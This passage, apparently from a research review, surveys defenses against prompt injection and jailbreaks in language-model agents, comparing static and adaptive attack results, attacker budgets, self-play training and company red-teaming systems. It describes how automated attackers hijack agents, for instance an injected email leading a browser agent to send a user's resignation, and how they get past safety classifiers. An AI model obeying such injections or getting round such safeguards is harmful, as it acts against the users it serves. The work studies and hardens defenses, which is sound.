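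In 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO on HarmBench and succeeded 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% with GCG, a gradient attack that had almost completely failed in the original adaptive test. The two tests used different requests and possibly different target models, so the effect of search effort can't be isolated. Still, the original search was probably too weak to find attacks that existed.

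Nasr and colleagues conclude that "a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of adversarial inputs" but that this does not generalize. They saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without the prompt defenses. They also note that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers optimized attacks inside the training loop. RPO also optimized attacks while optimizing its defense, but this was not enough to make it robust. One likely reason is that RPO could adjust only 20 tokens, whereas training can adjust all of a model's weights.

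### Would a readable prompt do better?

Nasr and colleagues did not test a prompt tuned by written critiques, and there are reasons to expect one to do better than RPO's suffix. RPO used gradients to choose tokens that made refusal more likely in one small model, whether or not those tokens expressed a rule. Zhou and colleagues left it to future work to find suffixes with a clear meaning. A critique-tuned prompt can state a rule that a model may apply to an attack it has never seen, and current models follow such rules much better than Llama-2 did. The type of attack also matters. The rule to act only on the user's own requests covers every prompt injection in principle, but no short rule separates all harmful requests from harmless ones.

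But readability alone is not enough. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are readable and rest on general principles, yet the search defeated them on three of four models. An attacker who obtains a readable rule also learns what to get around. The few adaptive tests of prompts and policies tuned by critiques gave mixed results. The adapted attack on the GEPA-tuned memory suffix succeeded 64.6% of the time on Kimi K2.6 and never on Claude, and attacks on EvoSafeHarness, which also relies on code, reached a 17.9% success rate.

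The 96% and 98% are therefore poor predictions for a critique-tuned prompt on a current model. But RPO also did well against fixed attacks, so a critique-tuned prompt's good results on them are still open to doubt. A fair comparison would run the same attacker, with the same budget, against one model with no defense, a hand-written prompt, a gradient-tuned suffix and a critique-tuned prompt. If the critique-tuned prompt has a real advantage, it should persist as the attacker's budget grows.

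### A trained defense at ten attempts and at 800

Defenses that change a model's weights can show an even larger gap between static and adaptive results. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection. Two of them give feedback on whole answers. Meta-SecAlign teaches the model to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one, and GRPO rewards or penalizes each answer. The third, SecOPD, gives feedback on each token. The model answers an input that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model, given the same input without the injection, computes how likely each token of that answer is. Training then discourages the unlikely tokens.

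The table shows attack success rates on SEP. In the static test, an attack counts as successful if any of six fixed attacks works. The simple adaptive test adjusts one kind of attack to the model's input format. For the last column, Peng and colleagues trained a separate PISmith attacker against each model and gave it ten attempts per case.

| | Static | Simple adaptive | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
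| Undefended | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of static attacks by more than two-thirds but gave almost no protection against PISmith. The simple adaptive test was misleading about this weakness, because its 5.5% attack success rate made Meta-SecAlign look safer than the static test did. SecOPD did far better than Meta-SecAlign on all three tests. An attack counted as successful only if all six judge calls agreed, which may make the rates slightly too low.

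Peng and colleagues also tested agents that use tools, but only with static attacks. SecOPD let through 4.7% of attacks overall, close to Meta-SecAlign's 5.5%, but it let through 24.8% in simulated Slack tasks. The researchers don't claim to have solved prompt injection and warn that future attacks may break the model.

Within two months, Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SecOPD, ran a stronger test. Their search made up to 800 attempts per case and succeeded against SecOPD 86.7% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier 9.0%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 9.0% success rate over ten attempts would rise to more than 99% over 800. This is only a rough guide, because real cases differ in difficulty and the two attackers use different methods.

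### The case for limited attackers

Defenders can reply that few systems face an attacker with 800 attempts, full knowledge of the defense and plenty of computing power, so a defense that such an attacker can break may still stop most of the attacks a system receives. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they recommend detectors as limited protection against unsophisticated attackers. They also state that they set out to learn whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break.

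Another objection is that adaptive tests make defenses hard to compare. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies the same fixed attacks to every defense, on the grounds that a comparison is meaningless if one defense faces a stronger attack than another. But a fixed attack can favor a defense that happens to block it. Testing every defense against an attacker with the same method and budget, while letting the attacks differ, avoids both problems. Such tests are harder to reproduce because, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, few researchers release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse.

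The defenders' reply is strongest when an attacker has to experiment on the live system and learns little from each failure. A job applicant who hides text in a CV may get one attempt per vacancy and never see the model's output. An operator can limit the number of requests per account, watch for repeated failures and close accounts. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that such limits help. Their strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of cases within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of 320. Against GLM-5.3, it succeeded in 99% of cases at both points, so a limit of 150 would not have helped. All the attacks aimed at harmless but unrequested actions, so these rates measure obedience to injections more than damage.

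The reply is weaker when attackers can practice elsewhere. Anyone can rent many of the models that operators use, reconstruct a likely system prompt and search for an attack without querying the operator's system. Rate limits and monitoring then apply only to the final attempt. An attacker can also spread one injection across many web pages and profit if a small fraction of the assistants that read it follow it.

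Attackers also do better when they keep what they learned from earlier cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of attacks when Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker started each case from nothing, but only 5% when that attacker carried its lessons over. Three weaker attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, so a defender who had tested only with those would have reported perfect resistance.

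### Measuring what an attack costs

The data from Nasr and colleagues so far offer little support for using defensive prompts to make attacks take more effort. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to succeed without a defense and 14 with either hand-written prompt. For Meta-SecAlign, the median was 37 in all three conditions.

These medians leave out the cases where the search failed, which can hide a real increase in cost. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting raised the median from 58 queries to only 73.5. But the search failed in 53% of those cases, so if failures count, the median case took more than 800 queries. An average over successful attacks alone has the same flaw. Chen and colleagues report that their own training method roughly doubled the average number of queries per successful attack, from 109 to 227. The number of successes also fell, from 65 of 80 cases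 to seven. A better measure is:

cost per success = queries spent on all cases / number of successes

If each failed search used all 800 queries, the number of queries per success rose nearly 30-fold, from about 300 to about 8,600. That would strongly support the defenders' argument, but the result comes from a model with retrained weights, not from a tuned prompt.

Besides queries, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts the computation that the attacking model uses, which varies with the method. Chen and colleagues put the average cost of a successful attack on their model at $34.90, up from $5.92. Such prices soon become outdated. With cheaper models, Chen and colleagues can run the full test of 80 cases for less than $200, or $2.50 for a search of 800 attempts. The low price helps attackers, but it also means that most developers of a defensive prompt could afford an adaptive test.

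Some proposed measures give too little weight to the attacker's effort. The usual success rate counts an attack that works at once the same as one that uses up its whole budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) discounts slower successes, but in its experiments even the slowest scores at least 0.8 out of 1. *PIArena* (2026) reports the average number of search rounds for each defense, which ranged from about one to 4.6, and a time of about eight seconds per case. Both are more informative than a success rate alone. A curve of success against budget, with and without the defense prompt, would let operators find the success rate for the attacker budget they expect.

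An operator who relies on monitoring also needs to know how likely each failed attempt is to trigger an alarm. If the chance is 2% and one alarm closes the attacker's account, an attacker who needs 14 attempts has a 75% chance of avoiding an alarm, while one who needs 227 has a 1% chance. A defense prompt that raised the number of attempts from 14 to 227 would make monitoring far more effective, even if it stopped no attack permanently. To test this, researchers would have to measure the alarm rate for an attacker who tries to avoid alarms, count false alarms among ordinary users, and check how often an attack developed on a private copy works on the first attempt against the real system.

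## Training model weights against an evolving attacker

The experiments on prompts leave open how much a defender gains from training against an evolving attacker, and whether the attacker's strength matters more than the variety of its attacks. Researchers who train model weights have studied both questions with better controls, because they can freeze the attacker or swap one collection of attacks for another while keeping the rest of the defender's training the same.

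Their results apply only partly to prompts, because weights can store far more information. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 1,000-token prompt holds at most about 2 kilobytes, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model usually take up 16 gigabytes. Training can therefore teach a model separate responses to thousands of attacks that a prompt would have to cover with a few rules.

### One model in both roles

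Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AEGIS, released Self-RedTeam in 2025 and published it in 2026. They proved that a defender at equilibrium responds safely to any prompt. In their experiments, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which is harmful half the time and harmless otherwise, and the defender answers the rewritten request. The attacker scores by getting a harmful answer or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so refusing everything doesn't help the defender. In both roles, the model can reason privately before it acts.

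For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a defender that never changed. GPT-4o sorted both sets of attacks using a published list of 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This is probably because an attack that works on a fixed defender keeps working, whereas the attacker has to find a new one when the defender learns to stop it.

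The next table shows the defender's gains on Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns give attack success rates on collections of jailbreaks, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. "Chat examples" means that training also included ordinary conversations. Without them, the model became much worse at general chat.

| | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
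|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Fixed attacks, chat examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, chat examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks overfitted to them. During training it quickly learned to stop nearly all of them, but it did worse than the self-play defender on most of the outside collections. Self-play lowered helpfulness by a few points, and its advantage shrank when training included chat examples.

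Attack variety can't explain the whole advantage. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet on this model its defender resisted jailbreaks about as well as the ordinary self-play defender. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, removing the private reasoning made the defender severely over-refuse, answering only 53% of the harmless requests.

Liu and colleagues also tested three attack methods that adapt to the model's replies. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play training lowered the success rates of two of them from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third method attacks over several turns of conversation, which the training never included, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. These comparisons are with the original model, not the defender trained on fixed attacks, so they don't isolate the benefit of an evolving attacker.

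### Every attacker against every defender

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, trained a separate attacker and defender for agents that use tools, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes a whole task, including the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the results the tools return. Any of these can contain the attack. The defender attempts each task several times, and a larger model judges every attempt:

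defender's reward = safety (+1 or −1) + usefulness (+1 or −1)

attacker's reward = −(average of the defender's rewards on the task)

A defender that refuses a legitimate task out of caution therefore earns zero, while one that stays safe and finishes the work earns 2.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues saved attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Each attacker wrote tasks from the same 100 held-out seeds, and every defender attempted them. The table shows the attack success rates for the first and last attackers and defenders. The top right number follows from their finding that later attackers did better against every defender.

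| | Base defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Early attacker | 55.8% | below 49.8% |
| Final attacker | 92.6% | 49.8% |

Both the attacker and the defender improved a great deal during training. The final attacker succeeded against the base defender far more often than the early attacker had, and the final defender cut the final attacker's success rate by 43 points. Because both sides improved, the success rate between the current attacker and defender at each stage fell only from 55.8% to 49.8%, which on its own could suggest that training achieved little.

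The full table can also reveal cycling, which would not show in the success rates of the current pairs alone. If both sides make real progress, attack success rates fall from left to right along every row, as the defender improves, and rise from top to bottom in every column, as the attacker improves. Wang and colleagues found this pattern throughout. A cycle like the one in the earlier three-prompt example would appear as a reversal, where a later defender does worse than an earlier one against an old attacker.

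Even a table without reversals covers only attackers from one training run, and the final attacker trained against a defender that kept changing. A new attacker trained against a fixed copy of the finished defender might succeed more than 49.8% of the time. The final attacker's improvement did carry over to two models that took no part in the training. Compared with the early attacker, it raised the success rate from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5.

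Wang and colleagues then froze the attacker, so it still wrote new tasks throughout the defender's training but no longer learned from the results. The table shows attack success rates on two outside benchmarks, the second of which focuses on attacks through tools.

| | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained defender | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% |
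| Evolving attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| Evolving attacker, weighted tasks | 17.8% | 31.3% |

The frozen attacker accounts for 58% of the total improvement on the first benchmark and 75% on the second. Letting the attacker learn accounts for another 26% and 20%. In AEGIS, too, most of the gain came before the attacker had evolved. On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, the frozen attacker brought the attack success rate down from 22.2% to 6.7%, and the complete method lowered it only slightly further, to 6.2%. An evolving attacker therefore seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the test.

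The last row of the table adds a rule that gives some tasks more influence on training:

w = 1 + λ × (σ − σ̄) / (largest distance of any σ from σ̄)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards over its attempts at one task, σ̄ is the average σ for tasks written from the same seed, and λ sets how much the weights can vary. The defender can learn from the difference between attempts if it fails half of them, but if it fails them all in the same way, σ is zero and reinforcement learning has no better attempt to reinforce. The weights apply to both the attacker's and the defender's updates. Weighting only the attacker's updates produced an even lower attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench, 14.1%, but the agent was considerably less capable in a test of everyday planning, where it completed 29% of the tasks, against 44% with shared weights.

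### More attacks and a weaker defense

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found a case in which the attacker that found more successful attacks supplied worse training data. They ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against undefended models on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, and saved every successful injection. They then trained separate copies of each model on each attacker's injections.

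On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues tested with 40 cases from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training. One was a published collection of injections, and the other two were searches that made about 250 attempts per case. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, He and colleagues' own attacker. In imitation training, the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection.

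| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger PISmith collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. Two equally good defenses would still differ by that much about one time in ten. If the true rates were 27.5% and 47.5%, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 90 cases per defense. The results are good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defense, but only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse to train on.

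Imitation training looks safer than reinforcement learning in the table partly because it made agents less useful, and an agent that seldom finishes tasks is also harder to hijack. Llama completed 40% of harmless tasks before training, but only about 16% after imitation training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks.

He and colleagues think this happened because both older attackers kept reusing a few strategies. RL-Hammer and PISmith include measures to encourage variety, but these measures reward different wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same attack. A defender trained on thousands of rephrased attacks may learn to resist only one or two strategies.

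To test this, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful attack worked, without details of the particular task. They turned the explanations into lists of numbers and looked for a small set of strategies that could reconstruct them:

min over D and Γ of ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

Each column of X represents one explanation, each column of D a strategy, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of Γ to zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. Another model then rated how fully the resulting dictionary of strategies explained a new attack, from 0 to 1.

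On the published injections from the test, RL-Hammer's dictionary leveled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's dictionary stopped improving after roughly the first fifth of training and sometimes got worse. Most later successes apparently added little new.

PIPETTE-Red puts this measure into the attacker's reward. If E is the share of an attack that the dictionary already explains, the extra reward is:

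coverage reward = (1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − E)

A successful attack earns 0.1 if the dictionary explains it almost completely (E = 0.9) and 0.8 if E = 0.2. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. The program regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy. The dictionary retains past strategies much as a pool of past opponents retains past attacks. The final dictionaries explained the published injections much better, with scores of about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama.

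Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the best defense in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama, so the collections differed in size as well as variety. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, since PIPETTE-Red's Qwen collection was only 16% larger than PISmith's, yet the number of hijacked cases fell from 19 to 8. Training on equal-sized random samples from each collection would be a cleaner test. He et al. say they haven't established that poor coverage of strategies is the only cause, or checked the model's ratings against human ones.

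PIPETTE-Red attacks the original model, and the defender trains on the results once, so the attacker never adapts to a changing defender. Its success suggests that an attacker with a direct incentive to vary its strategies may provide some of the benefit that Self-RedTeam gets from a changing opponent. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass can't find weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model.

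The complete method adds feedback on each token, because a single score for a whole task gives the same zero to an agent that obeys an injection and to one that ignores it but abandons the task. The feedback depends on whether the model would be more likely to write that token if told to ignore the injection or if told to follow it. He and colleagues also trained the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. With the complete method, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of harmless tasks, up from 62% before training.

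The stronger of the two searches hijacked the undefended Qwen3.6-27B in 28 of 40 cases, the SecOPD version in 12, and the PIPETTE version in 2. On GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE reduced the number of hijacked cases from 37 to 4. These are large improvements, but the model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and SecOPD had also looked strong until it faced 800 attempts per case.

### What the companies report

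OpenAI and Anthropic use similar methods on a much larger scale. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the defender is an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker tried each injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revised the injection and tried again. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and an injected email got the agent to send the user's resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all users.

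The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. However, OpenAI did not report success rates from before or after the update, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model of the same name that trained alongside a varied group of defenders, with about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. In a copy of a published prompt injection contest, with scenarios not used in training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. After practicing on a simulation, it also attacked a real vending machine agent in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting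 an expensive item's price to $0.50.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, it fails one-sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that the training did not harm the model's general abilities or make it start refusing legitimate requests.

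The 0.05% figure was measured in new environments but with the same attacker that supplied the training attacks, so it is a fixed-attack test as defined here. GPT-Red can react to a model's replies during an attack, but OpenAI does not describe training it further against GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is also an average over attempts, so it understates what a persistent attacker could achieve and can hide weak spots. For one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, OpenAI says only that the success rate fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

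Anthropic's automated system, Anvil, uses Claude to search for ways around the company's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared its automated attacker with participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The test covered eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of the classifiers that block such requests. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

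*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026), a news report, identifies the system as Anvil and adds results from other areas. Anvil got past the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking half an hour to three and a half hours. It found a first substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a system that both searches for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards, but the figures above measure only the attacker. If anything, Anvil's success against all three generations of classifiers is evidence of weaknesses in those classifiers. In PIPETTE, the attacker that succeeded more often didn't reliably produce the better defender, so a stronger attacker is no substitute for testing the resulting defense.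 Anthropic says it can't assure any specific level of protection against future attackers, because attackers keep adapting.

A company has some advantages in testing its own defense. OpenAI's attacker could read the browser agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and few outsiders could afford to train anything like GPT-Red. But the company chooses the scenarios, what counts as success and which results to publish. If its attacker never tries some strategy, both training and testing will miss it, and the measured success rate can approach zero while the weakness remains. Anthropic set its own goal for automated testing in February 2026 and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, planned to assess it through a report comparing the automated tests' findings with those of the bounties. An outside team could reduce these problems by building its own attacker and publishing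 every result, including those for attacks the company hadn't considered.

### What may carry over to prompts

Attack variety probably matters at least as much for optimizing prompts as for training weights, because a critic reads only a few failures at a time. ProTeGi writes its critiques from groups of four errors. Suppose these are drawn at random from the successful attacks. If one tactic makes up 86.3% of those attacks, as with the lone attacker in Self-RedTeam, at most 45% of groups will contain two or more tactics. If no tactic exceeds 30%, at least 97% will. A critic shown only one tactic is likely to suggest a rule against that tactic, while one shown several may be more likely to look for what they have in common.

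A prompt optimizer could use PIPETTE-Red's reward without access to the defender's weights, because the reward depends only on the text of an attack and whether it succeeded. Varied attacks might lead the critic to a general rule, or the optimizer might add a clause for every strategy until the prompt becomes long and brittle. Researchers could find out by tuning a separate prompt for each of the three PIPETTE collections, with the same number of attacks and the same length limit, and then testing the prompts with a search not used in the tuning.

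SIMBA already does something similar to AgentSafeEvo's weighting rule by looking for inputs on which repeated attempts get very different scores. Reinforcement learning needs a better attempt to reinforce, but when optimizing a prompt, an input on which every attempt fails may be just as useful, because a critic can still explain what went wrong.

Written critiques may also partly replace PIPETTE's feedback on each token, since a critique can state whether the agent obeyed the injection or gave up on the task. AEGIS similarly uses separate critiques for missed attacks and false alarms. An operator could also write PIPETTE's two checks into a system prompt. When He and colleagues added these checks to reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 45% to 57%, and the attack success rate fell from 3.6% to 2.4%. But they trained the model to carry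 out the checks, and a model that only reads them in a prompt may not follow them as reliably.

Almost no experiments on prompts have isolated the benefit of letting the attacker learn. AgentSafeEvo's frozen attacker kept writing new tasks, so its comparison separates the effect of an improving attacker from the effect of new attacks. The AEGIS comparison did not separate them because it used a static set of attacks. AgentSafeEvo's experiment could be repeated on a prompt without training any weights. OpenAI already uses the browser attacker's discoveries to retrain the model and to revise the safety instructions in the agent's context, but it has not published figures on how much those instructions help by themselves.
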